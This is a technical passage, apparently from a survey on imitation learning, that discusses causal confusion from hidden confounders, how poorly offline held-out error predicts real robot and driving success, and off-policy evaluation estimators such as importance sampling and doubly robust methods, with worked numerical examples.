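Only the colour could block this path, so the condition fails. The previous action is correlated with the colour but does not lie on the path.

A delivery van gives a different result. Its driver speeds exactly when the delivery is late, and the van skids if it speeds on ice, which the driver cannot see. A lamp on the dashboard comes on if the delivery is late, the road is icy, or both. The driver ignores the lamp, but the log records only the lamp and the driver's action. The path is

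action ← lateness → lamp ← ice → skid.

The lamp is a common effect, so the path is blocked unless the policy uses the lamp. Suppose lateness and ice are independent and each occurs on half of trips. The driver skids on 25% of trips. A clone without the lamp speeds at random on half its trips and also skids on 25%. A clone with the lamp speeds on two thirds of trips when it is lit and never when it is dark. This clone disagrees with the driver on 33% of trips, compared with 50% for the clone without the lamp, but it skids on 33% because the lamp is always lit on ice. The extra information makes the policy worse even with unlimited data, which cannot happen in the fully observed case that Spencer and colleagues defend.

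We cannot confirm the diagram from the log, because the records would be the same if the driver did watch the lamp and sped up two-thirds of the time when it was lit. In that case, the lamp would be a cause of the action, and the clone that used it would match the driver.

Even when the policy can see a variable missing from the log at deployment, the log may not show how the demonstrator used it. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. Suppose a carer dresses patients who each have one injured arm, and starts with the left arm in 70% of the logged sessions. If 70% of those patients had an injured left arm, the carer may start with the injured arm, but if only 30% did, the carer may start with the healthy one. The log doesn't record the injuries, so it fits both rules.

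Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when the hidden variable does not affect how states change and its distribution in the log is unknown, two expert policies can produce identical data even though one is the best possible policy for a reward under which the other is the worst. But if the reward does not depend on the hidden variable, and every value of it that occurs at deployment also occurred in the log, any policy that reproduces the logged frequencies of states and actions is optimal. A log that omits the variable cannot be used to detect a change in the variable's distribution.

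### Inferring the hidden variable from history

A policy can sometimes work out a hidden variable while it acts. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, consider a variable that stays fixed throughout a run. In their simplest task, only the expert knows which of several buttons is correct. Each press gives feedback on whether it was right, but the feedback is sometimes false. A learner that remembers its presses and the feedback should eventually find the correct button.

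Suppose an expert presses the correct one of five buttons 80% of the time, and the signal after each press is false 30% of the time. A policy cloned from this expert presses button 1 at random and gets the signal "wrong". By Bayes' rule, the probability that button 1 is correct should fall from 20% to about 10%. But the policy learned from histories in which the expert chose the button, so a press was strong evidence that the button was correct. The expert presses button 1 with probability 0.8 if it is correct and 0.05 if it is not. If the policy treats its own press as the same evidence, its estimate rises to 63% despite the signal. It will probably press button 1 again, which strengthens the error. In Swamy and colleagues' simulation with these settings, the cloned policy was still at the chance level of 20% after 2,000 steps, while a policy trained through interaction matched the expert.

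The correct calculation treats the learner's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about the hidden variable, and infers that variable only from the signals that follow the actions. The network that misreads the traffic light makes the same mistake as the cloned policy, because it treats its own previous action as evidence of the light's colour.

Swamy and colleagues prove that interactive methods can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden variable and early mistakes are recoverable. A log is a poor test of the first condition because the expert's own actions in it reveal the variable. A clone could predict the expert well from past presses even if the signals were pure noise.

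### Using a noisy measurement

Some logs contain a proxy, which is a noisy measurement of the hidden variable. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, give the example of a driver who responds to the car's speed and the road's grip. The log records the speed and the readings from an unreliable slip sensor, but not the grip. A policy cloned from the speed and the readings learns to interpret that particular sensor, so it can fail in a car whose sensor has different errors, even though the driver's rule has not changed.

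Bo and Ghassami's method, CausIL, is designed to learn the action that the driver would take most often if someone set the speed to s while the grip varied as it usually does. This target does not depend on the sensor, but it leaves out how the driver adjusts to grip. If the road is dry 80% of the time, and the driver brakes late on dry roads and early on icy ones, the target is always to brake late. Bo and Ghassami accept that cloning with the measurements is often sensible when nothing shifts.

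Let A be the action, U the grip, W the sensor reading and Z the speed one step earlier. If U, W and Z take a few discrete values, we can write the probabilities as matrices. For each current speed s,

P(A | Z, s) = P(A | U, s) · P(U | Z, s)

P(W | Z, s) = P(W | U) · P(U | Z, s).

The log gives estimates of both left-hand sides. Multiplying the matrix for A by the inverse of the matrix for W cancels the unknown P(U | Z, s). Multiplying the result by P(W), which equals P(W | U) · P(U), cancels the sensor's errors as well:

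P(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) · P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ · P(W).

The equations hold only if the earlier speed affects the action solely through the current speed and the grip, and the sensor's reading depends on the grip alone. No other hidden variable may link speed to action, and every speed must be possible at every level of grip. The earlier speed and the sensor must also distinguish all the levels of grip, or the inverse will not recover the target. An engineer can check from the log whether a matrix is invertible, but not whether it has as many rows as there are levels of grip. The other conditions also involve the unrecorded grip, so the engineer cannot confirm them from the log.

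Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on simulated data and on real vital signs from intensive care, with blood lactate as the hidden variable. CausIL's errors were lower and steadier than cloning's when the patients or the measurement changed. But the hospital records did not include treatments, so they generated the clinicians' actions from a rule of the form CausIL assumes. They compared actions on recorded states and did not let the policies act.

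### Using an earlier state as an instrument

In other cases the hidden variable is a disturbance that a good policy should not reproduce. Suppose a drone pilot's rule is to correct a sideways displacement s with the action −0.5s, but a distraction makes the pilot push the stick to the right for several steps. The drone drifts right, so the log contains many steps in which it is too far right and the pilot is still pushing right. If s has variance 1 and its covariance with the disturbance is 0.2, ordinary regression gives a coefficient of −0.3 instead of −0.5. The cloned policy will therefore correct too weakly, even if it is trained on more data of the same kind.

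An instrumental variable can remove this bias. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, use an earlier state, from before the disturbance began. It must satisfy three conditions:

- It is related to the current state.
- It affects the current action only through the current state.
- It is independent of the disturbance.

In the linear case, dividing the covariance of the action with the earlier state by the covariance of the current state with the earlier state gives −0.5. The disturbance drops out because it is unrelated to the earlier state.

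One can check directly in the log whether the earlier and current states are related, but it is harder to tell how far back the earlier state should be, because nobody knows how long the disturbance lasts. Zeng and colleagues found that earlier instrument methods, which assume that the disturbance affects only two successive actions, did much worse when it affected three. They therefore propose a test that fits a rule using a candidate earlier state, subtracts the rule's prediction from the recorded action, and checks whether the remainder is independent of the candidate. Given enough data, a valid instrument always passes this test.

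An invalid instrument may also pass the test. Zeng and colleagues prove that every candidate passes if the system is linear and all the noise is Gaussian. The fitting step makes the remainder uncorrelated with the candidate, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The test can expose invalid instruments only under further assumptions, such as non-Gaussian noise in a linear system, and only if the disturbance enters the actions as modeled.

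Zeng and colleagues added disturbances to three simulated tasks. The test eventually chose a valid instrument in more than 80% of cases, and their policies outperformed plain cloning. The policies also outperformed plain cloning in versions of the tasks without any confounder, especially when demonstrations were few, so at least part of the method's advantage must come from something other than removing confounding.

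## Whether error on held-out recordings predicts success

The causal methods above rest on assumptions that cannot be fully confirmed from a log. Most engineers choose between policies more simply, by scoring each one on held-out recordings and running the one with the lowest error. To test how well this works, researchers score many policies offline, run them all, and compare the ranking by error with the ranking by success.

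The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If n is the number of policies and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's places in the two rankings, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and near 0 for unrelated rankings. A good policy has low error and high success, so the ideal correlation between error and success is −1. Some driving scores are higher for better policies, so their ideal correlation with success is 1.

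*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) compared six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks. Cowling cites its finding about checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one, where 100% worse means the policy never succeeds.

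### Four kinds of policy on one arm

Cowling's study of the ball-and-basket task, which included the motionless arm, is a more detailed test. He trained four kinds of policy:

- ACT, which directly predicts a chunk of 100 actions.
- Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise.
- SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model.
- π0.5, a larger vision-language-action model, of which he trained only the part that produces actions.

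Each kind of policy learned from sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. Cowling scored 82 checkpoints on 25 further demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 rollouts on the real arm. His main score was action error, the average absolute difference between the policy's joint commands and the demonstrator's over the steps the robot would carry out before the next prediction.

Every kind of policy succeeded more often when trained on more demonstrations. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. Action error also fell with more demonstrations, so within each kind of policy it was negatively correlated with success. To test how much of this correlation the number of demonstrations could explain, Cowling simulated 5,000 sets of results in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on that number, and calculated the correlation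 in each set.

| Policy | ρ between action error and success | ρ expected from the number of demonstrations alone (95% range) | ρ among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses cut | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
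| Diffusion Policy, pauses kept | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

The observed correlations are about what the number of demonstrations would produce by itself. That number is a common cause of both quantities:

action error ← number of demonstrations → success.

If an engineer already knows how many demonstrations a policy learned from, knowing its action error barely helps predict whether the policy will succeed. Similarly, in the traffic light example, the previous action did not help predict the demonstrator's next action once the colour of the light was known.

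The near-zero correlations among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations are partly due to noise. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and ACT's checkpoints differed by no more than expected by chance. SmolVLA's checkpoints differed more. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their action errors differed by only about 1%.

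### Comparing different kinds of policy

Engineers also use held-out error to choose between kinds of policy, but in Cowling's results the policies with lower error generally did worse. At 200 demonstrations, action error and success had a correlation of +0.90, counting Diffusion Policy with and without the pauses as two entries. With only five entries, a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

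Part of the inversion comes from the different horizons, since Cowling scored ACT on 100 steps and Diffusion Policy on 24. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 had the same horizon, 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations their action errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

Almost all of the difference came from rollouts in which the arm never started. Across all training sets, SmolVLA left the arm at rest in 47% of rollouts, while π0.5 always moved it. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the rollouts in which the arm started, and π0.5 in 73%. SmolVLA's action error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18), but strongly with success once it had started (−0.81). Action error may therefore help predict how well a policy finds and grips the ball. But the stronger correlation spans training sets of different sizes,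 so the number of demonstrations may again explain much of it.

Cutting the pauses from the training data made Diffusion Policy far more successful, but its held-out scores became slightly worse. The scores are not strictly comparable because the trimmed and untrimmed recordings contain different frames, but they showed no sign of improvement. Cowling saw a similar mismatch when he kept the pauses but retrained two policies with averaged weights, a common way to smooth out fluctuations in training. The arm started in 12 of 20 rollouts with averaging and 2 of 20 without it, while action error changed by at most 1.5%. He tested only two pairs, on different days, so the difference may come from chance variation between training runs rather than from the averaging.

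Cowling's paper is a single-author preprint about one task on one robot arm in one laboratory. It shows that held-out error can be a very poor predictor of success, but not how often this happens in other settings.

### When the loss rises and the actions improve

Held-out loss, the quantity engineers most often monitor during training, may not measure errors in the actions. It does for ACT, but Diffusion Policy learns to remove noise added to demonstrations during training, and its loss measures how well it does this at every noise level.

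A simplified version shows why the two can diverge. Let a be the demonstrator's action, ε random noise with variance 1, and σ the noise level. The network receives the observation, the noise level and the corrupted action

x = a + σε,

and must estimate ε. Its loss is the average of (ε̂ − ε)², where ε̂ is its estimate. Suppose the network has memorised its training data and takes the clean action to be m, a similar action from another demonstration. It then estimates

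ε̂ = (x − m)/σ = ε + (a − m)/σ,

so its squared error is (a − m)²/σ². If m differs from a by 0.1, this is only 0.01 at a noise level of 1, but 4 at a noise level of 0.05. A network that always answered "no noise" would have an average squared error of 1. The memorising network is four times worse at this noise level, yet the action that it finally produces is only 0.1 away from the demonstrator's.

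Cowling measured held-out loss and action error in 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs. As training went on, held-out loss rose to between 2.8 and 5.3 times its value at the first checkpoint for Diffusion Policy, and to between 2.0 and 2.9 times for SmolVLA. Over the same period, action error fell by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA with 200 demonstrations, and stayed about level with small training sets. Cowling attributes these results to the kind of memorisation described above. SmolVLA uses flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to a clean action, and memorisation has a similar effect on its loss.

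In every one of these Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA runs, held-out loss was lowest at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training. Stopping there would have left action error up to 41% higher than at the end of training. Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the robot, so he could not show that success rose as action error fell. He does cite a community experiment in which Diffusion Policy's held-out loss rose while its success in simulation improved.

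### Scoring only the steps that matter

Even an error measured in actions may give too much weight to harmless differences. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper moving a bottle. The grasp must be precise, but the path to the destination can be higher or lower without harm. Carrying the bottle takes up most of the recording, so the average error over all steps mainly measures how closely the policy copies an arbitrary path.

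Their score, CI-MSE, is a mean squared error that leaves out such steps. They calculate it as follows:

1. A vision-language model watches each held-out demonstration and marks the critical intervals. These are the parts where the robot handles an object with a purpose, works precisely near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky. The instructions are the same for every task.
2. The policy predicts actions for the recorded observations. If the robot will average overlapping predictions when it acts, the program averages them here too.
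3. The program compares predicted and recorded actions within the critical intervals. It may match an action to a slightly earlier or later one, so that a small difference in timing does not count as an error.
4. The score is the median error over the critical steps.

Huang and colleagues tested 27 checkpoints of vision-language-action models on a simulated benchmark with 49 tasks. CI-MSE had a correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary mean squared error. The policy with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best policy, which had the lowest CI-MSE. Most of the gain came from the choice of steps, since restricting the ordinary error to the critical intervals, with no other change, gave −0.78. The settings for averaging and timing were the best found in a search over the same checkpoints, so −0.87 may be slightly too favourable.

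In Cowling's experiments, action error almost always fell as the training set grew. But when Huang and colleagues varied only the amount of training data, ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, so the policies that succeeded more often tended to have higher errors. For CI-MSE the correlation was −0.70. An engineer therefore can't assume that the policy with lower ordinary error was trained on more data. However, Huang and colleagues' comparison contains only five checkpoints, and their other comparisons within a family contain three to six.

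They also tested policies on a real arm, with four tasks and four policies per comparison. When the same people had collected the training and held-out demonstrations, the correlation between CI-MSE and rollout success was −1.00, a perfect match, in three of four comparisons and −0.40 in the other. When different people had collected them, the correlations ranged from −1.00 to +0.40. A policy that has learned one operator's style has a larger error on another operator's recordings, even if both styles work. Changing the scenery in simulation also removed most of CI-MSE's advantage over ordinary error. With new backgrounds and table textures, the correlation was −0.66 for CI-MSE and −0.68 for ordinary error.

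Scoring only selected steps can reveal that a policy relies on the wrong feature, as well as remove harmless differences. Policies A and B at the traffic light both have an error of 5% on the full log. If we score only the steps where the light has just changed, policy A, which copies the previous action, is wrong every time, while policy B is still wrong 5% of the time. But this works only if we know which steps to select. The moment when an arm must leave its rest position involves no contact, precision or visible difficulty, so CI-MSE would probably leave it out and also fail to detect that the arm stays still.

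### Sixty-seven scores for one connector

If one offline score is unreliable, an engineer might try many and keep the one that best predicts success. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) show that few scores may predict success when this search is done strictly. They trained 281 policies to grasp a network cable's connector with a five-fingered robot hand and insert it in a socket. They ran about 1,700 trials on the real robot and calculated 67 offline scores, including held-out loss, several distances from the demonstrator's actions, and measures of how smooth the policy's predicted path is.

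With 67 scores, three or four would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none were related to success. Abbas and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests. They also required at least ten checkpoints and a correlation that kept its sign when they left out any single policy. Five scores passed, all for the insertion skill and all among 21 checkpoints of iDP3, a policy family that uses 3D point clouds. No score passed in groups that mixed image-based and point-cloud policies. Among the 21 iDP3 checkpoints, held-out loss had almost no correlation with insertion success (+0.08).

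The five successful scores had Pearson correlations of −0.70 to −0.80 with insertion success. They measure the speed, length, directness, jerkiness and high-frequency content of the predicted path, and they agree so closely that they amount to a single measure of smoothness. Abbas and colleagues found that policies with jittery predictions tended to hover at the socket and miss it. None of the five scores measures prediction error, because four describe only the path the policy predicts from recorded observations, and the fifth compares that path's length, not its individual actions, with a reference.

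Smoothness would be a risky criterion for other policies. A policy that predicted no movement would have the shortest and least jerky path possible, and one that copied its own past motion would also look smooth. The score can rank the iDP3 checkpoints because their main fault was apparently jitter, but we would have to watch some rollouts from another family of policies to learn whether jitter is the main fault there too.

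None of the 67 scores predicted whether the hand would pull the connector out of its first socket. Abbas and colleagues suggest that failed attempts start to go wrong when the hand first touches the connector, a contact that replayed recordings can't reproduce.

Some changes to the policy's input had effects much larger than the differences the scores could detect. When Abbas and colleagues cropped the point cloud to a box around the connector, iDP3's success rate at pulling it out rose from 0 to 100%. Without the crop, the policy may have relied on irrelevant surroundings. But the program selects 2,048 points after cropping, so the crop also shows the connector in more detail. The experiment shows that cropping caused the improvement, but not which of these two effects mattered.

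### Driving scores

Researchers in autonomous driving met the same problem earlier, partly because trials on public roads are expensive. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently. It also found that the offline score predicted driving performance considerably better when the held-out data and error measure were well chosen. Huang and colleagues later found the same for robot arms.

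An extreme case came from nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. The standard score there is the L2 error, the distance between the positions a planner proposes and those where the human driver went. AD-MLP, the planner in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023), used only the car's own motion and past trajectory, but its L2 error was about 20% lower than that of planners that interpret the surroundings. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) confirmed that information about the car's own state was enough for a state-of-the-art result, and attributed this partly to the dataset's imbalance.

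These planners resemble policy A. A car usually keeps moving much as it just was, so its recent motion predicts the human driver's path well. But a planner without cameras can't brake for a pedestrian unless the car is already braking. The L2 error on nuScenes therefore doesn't reveal this kind of causal misalignment, and can be lower for a planner that has it.

Newer benchmarks try to measure the quality of a plan instead of its distance from the human path. NAVSIM takes a planned path of four seconds, moves the other road users as they moved in the recording, and gives the plan a score:

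PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12.

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, C its comfort, and EP its progress along the route. A serious collision sets the whole score to zero. The test is still open-loop in that other road users don't react to the car.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The Bench2Drive score multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Of 15 methods, eight had complete results on both benchmarks. The two rankings of these eight had a correlation of 0.90 and differed on the order of 3 of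 the 28 pairs.

This is much better than L2 error, for which Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven methods, though the values they list give about −0.14. With so few methods, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest correlation with closed-loop driving, at 0.83, while collision avoidance had only 0.45. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which left little difference to rank, so the low correlation does not mean that collisions matter less. The 0.45 also depends heavily on one planner, SafeDrive. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published values would be 0.89 for progress and 0.67 for collision avoidance.

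SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. On NAVSIM it had beaten both of them on collisions, drivable area, time to collision and progress, and comfort was near-perfect for every planner. So no formula that increases with each of these measures could rank the three planners as Bench2Drive did. Wang and colleagues suggest that SafeDrive drives too cautiously and is penalized for slowness. This is doubtful because SafeDrive had a higher progress score than the two planners that overtook it, and because the version of Bench2Drive used for these results reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the main score. SafeDrive may instead cope less well when other road users react, which NAVSIM does not test.

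The sample also has only eight methods, which use different networks, sensors and training data. A planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points from run to run, which is more than the gap between Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. Bench2Drive scores come from a simulator, so a high correlation with them does not guarantee a high correlation with driving performance on real roads.

### Questions about the road

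Some offline tests ask a model about a traffic scene instead of having it drive. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) gives 15 vision-language models three groups of questions, about what is visible in one image, what the model can piece together from several views or moments, and what will happen next. The same models then drive through 100 simulated scenarios. Their scores on the three groups correlated with their driving scores at 0.664, 0.596 and 0.418, respectively.

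The declining values are weak evidence that perception matters more for driving than prediction. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.418 or stronger would arise by chance about one time in eight, and the differences between the three correlations are even less certain. Most of the models also drove very poorly. The best had an average driving score of 12.6, and nine of the 15 scored below 1.3, so much of the ranking reflects small differences between models that failed at the task.

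*DriveHierarchy* also tests this more directly, by training a model further on some of the questions to change its abilities and then measuring whether it drives better. The model, a version of Qwen3-VL, started with a driving score of 0.9. Training on questions about distance and location raised the score to 4.9, and training on questions about several views and spatial relations raised it to 5.2. Training on questions about what other road users would do next raised it to 4.6, although the model's scores on 11 of the 13 other kinds of question fell.

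This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the training themselves. But three quite different sets of questions produced similar gains, so the improvement may come from something they share, such as practice with traffic images. A comparison with equally long training on irrelevant questions would help settle this.

Recent surveys caution against relying on offline driving scores alone. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using them as auxiliary indicators because they can't measure how errors accumulate or whether the policy can recover. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that distance from the recorded path is limited evidence of safe driving by itself.

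### From a ranking to a cause

An offline score can rank policies almost perfectly even when some of them fail because they rely on a wrong feature, not because of ordinary misprediction. A variation on the traffic light example shows this.

Consider a family of policies that copy the previous action at a share q of steps, chosen at random, and read the light perfectly at the others. On the log, their error is 0.05q. In closed loop, a copied action is wrong if the previous action was right and the light has changed, or if the previous action was wrong and the light has not changed. In a long run, the share of wrong steps, e, therefore satisfies

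e = q(0.05(1 − e) + 0.95e), which gives e = 0.05q/(1 − 0.9q).

Policies that copy the previous action at 20%, 50% and 90% of steps have errors of 1%, 2.5% and 4.5% on the log, and 1.2%, 4.5% and 24% in closed loop. Ranking them by log error gives the same order as ranking them by closed-loop error, but all their failures come from copying. A second family of policies ignores the previous action and misreads the light at various rates. Each of these policies has the same error on the log and in closed loop, so the rankings match again. Because the rank correlation is perfect within both families, we can't use it to identify which family a policy belongs to.

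Across the two families, error on the log no longer ranks policies by how well they drive. A policy that misreads the light 10% of the time has more than twice the log error of one that copies at 90% of steps, but it drives much better. Wang and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a study by the driving company Waymo. Within one family of networks, closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop loss as data and computing power grew, but the relationship did not hold between families.

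A failed ranking does not show that a policy relies on a wrong feature. Different horizons (as in Cowling), different operators (as in Huang and colleagues), a small number of rollouts, or a change in conditions that affects some policies more than others can spoil a ranking even if every policy uses the right features. Rank correlation also does not measure the size of the gap between prediction error and execution error. The offline score could rank a family of policies correctly even if all of them failed in closed loop, as long as some failed slightly less often.

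Offline scores are more informative about causes when they are designed for a particular failure. Cowling proposes one for arms that never start. He would show each policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations, where the arm is at rest, and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. If the policies that fail this check are the same ones that leave the real arm motionless, engineers could detect the fault without a rollout. To learn whether a policy holds still because the arm is at rest, they would still have to change only the arm's apparent position.

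## Estimating outcomes from logged data

Checking the opening frames can catch an arm that never starts, but only because someone already knows about that fault. Off-policy evaluation is a more general method that uses a log from one policy to estimate how much reward another policy would earn. The tested policy can choose different actions from the demonstrator without penalty, as long as they lead to good outcomes. But the log has to contain outcomes, such as a reward of 1 for each successful grasp.

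Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three activities, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. A score on held-out recordings involves only seeing. Whether a car would avoid an accident if it braked hard is a question about doing, and answering it from a log requires further assumptions. The estimators below differ mainly in the assumptions they require.

### Weighting whole drives

Let π₀ be the policy that produced the log and π the policy under test. Importance sampling gives a recorded run more weight if π was more likely than π₀ to take the recorded actions. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the weight of a run as

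W = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T, with wₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ).

The estimate is the average of W · R over all recorded runs, where R is the total reward of a run. It doesn't require a model of the environment. The light changes with the same probability whichever policy is driving, so this probability cancels from the ratio.

Over many logs, the estimates average out to the true value under four conditions:

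- We know the probabilities with which π₀ chose its actions.
- The log contains every variable that influenced both those choices and the outcome.
- π₀ had some chance of taking every action that π would take, in every state that π would reach. This condition is called coverage.
- Nobody used the same runs to train π.

Spencer and colleagues' density ratio C concerns the coverage of states alone, whereas importance sampling also needs coverage of actions.

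Suppose we have many recorded 100-step drives by the perfect demonstrator at the traffic light, and we want to estimate the score of policy A, which repeats the previous action. A drive's score R is the share of steps at which the action suits the light. Its weight W is 1 if the demonstrator repeated the previous action at every step, and 0 otherwise. W is 1 only if the light never changes, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Every action in those drives is right, so R is 1 and the average of W · R over all drives is also about 0.6%, far below policy A's true score of about 55%.

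If we count wrong steps instead of right ones, the same method estimates zero mistakes, because the few drives with any weight contain none. Policy A therefore looks either almost always wrong or never wrong, depending on which steps we count. The estimates contradict each other because coverage fails. With coverage, the expected weight is 1, and the two ways of scoring agree on average. Here the weights average 0.006, a warning sign that an engineer can see in the log.

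The self-normalised form, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights:

estimate = Σ W · R / Σ W, summed over the recorded runs.

With coverage, its bias disappears as the log grows, and it usually varies less than the ordinary form. But for policy A it gives 100%, because it averages over only the drives in which the light never changed. A log of 50 drives has a 74% chance of containing no such drive, in which case the formula gives no answer.

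Jiang and Li also describe a step-wise form, which weights the reward at step t by the product of only the ratios up to t. This keeps the part of each drive before the light first changes and raises the ordinary estimate to 19%. No form can use the rest of the drive, which is where policy A would go wrong.

### A driver who makes mistakes

Coverage returns if the recorded driver sometimes takes the wrong action, say at random 10% of the time. At a step where policy A's action suits the light, the driver takes the same action with probability 0.9, so the ratio wₜ is 1/0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, and the average of its square is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. At a step where policy A's action doesn't suit the light, the ratio is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its average is again 1, but the average of its square is 10.

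These factors multiply over the drive. Averaged over all the ways the light may change, the squared weight of a 100-step drive is more than 10⁹⁶. The estimate is now unbiased, but no conceivable log is large enough to make it accurate.

In practice almost every weight would be zero, because a drive gets a nonzero weight only if the driver repeated one action 100 times in a row, which happens in about one drive in six million. In 96% of those drives, the light never changed and the driver made no mistake, so a self-normalised estimate from a single such drive would most likely be 100% again. The drives that would correct the estimate are even rarer and have very large weights.

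Jiang and Li show that this difficulty does not come from a poor choice of formula. They consider problems in which no two histories ever lead to the same state, so that nothing learned after one history carries over to another. In such a problem, the variance of any unbiased estimate from a single run is at least

Σₜ E[ (w₁ · … · wₜ₋₁)² · Var(V(sₜ)) ],

where V(sₜ) is the reward still to be expected from state sₜ, and the variance is over the states that may follow the history so far. The squared weights appear in the bound itself, so a better estimator needs some knowledge about how the environment works.

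### Combining steps from different drives

The most common such assumption is that the current state contains everything that affects the next state and reward. At the traffic light, the colour and the previous action are enough. We can then combine steps from different drives, so we don't need a single drive that matches policy A from beginning to end.

Fitted Q evaluation does this by regression. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and following the tested policy afterwards. The method starts with Q₀ = 0 and repeatedly fits

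Qₖ₊₁(s, a) ≈ r + Σ π(a′ | s′) · Qₖ(s′, a′), summed over a′,

to the logged steps, where r is the recorded reward and s′ the next state. After k rounds, Qₖ estimates the reward over k remaining steps. The log needs no action probabilities, and the actions a′ come from the tested policy, so the estimate is about that policy and not about the driver.

This works well for policy A with the imperfect driver. The informative steps are those where the driver repeats the previous action even though it no longer suits the light. They make up 1.4% of the log, so 1,000 drives contain about 1,400 of them. A table with one entry for each combination of light, previous action and current action would give an estimate close to the true 55%.

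With the perfect demonstrator, the log contains no wrong actions, so the estimate depends on what the regression predicts for them. If the missing entries in the table stay at zero, the estimate for policy A is 19%. A neural network will probably predict a full reward at every step, since every reward it saw in training was the same. The estimate is then 100% for every policy. Jiang and Li warn that a regression's bias is generally hard to measure from the data, which makes its estimates less credible.

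Extreme rewards can also mislead the squared-error fit. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested the fit in a simulation whose rewards were occasionally very large. Across 400 repetitions, all the estimates from a method that estimates the whole distribution of rewards stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, while a notable share of the squared-error estimates fell outside this range. Tasks that only succeed or fail don't have this problem.

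### Correcting a regression with weights

The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences. Let Q̂ be a regression estimate, and let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂(s, a) over the actions that the tested policy might take. Working backwards from the end of a recorded run, with discounting left out,

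Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ · (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)),

and the estimate is the average of D₁ over the runs. The term in brackets is the regression's error on what actually happened.

A doubly robust estimate can have lower variance than importance sampling even when its regression is wrong. Suppose the recorded driver takes the tested action with probability 0.1, and the action succeeds 30% of the time. Importance sampling scores each recorded success with that action as 10 and everything else as 0, which gives an average of 0.3 and a variance of 2.91. If a regression wrongly predicts a 40% success rate, the doubly robust estimate starts at 0.4 and adds 10 times the difference between the outcome and 0.4 whenever the driver took the action. The average is still 0.3, but the variance falls to 2.19. A perfect prediction would lower it only to 2.10, because the remaining variance comes from chance in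 the outcome.

The estimator is called doubly robust because, when the weights must also be estimated, it is still correct in large samples if either the weights or the regression are right. But neither can make up for missing coverage. In the perfect demonstrator's log, the weight is zero as soon as the light changes, so the correction disappears and only the regression's extrapolation remains.

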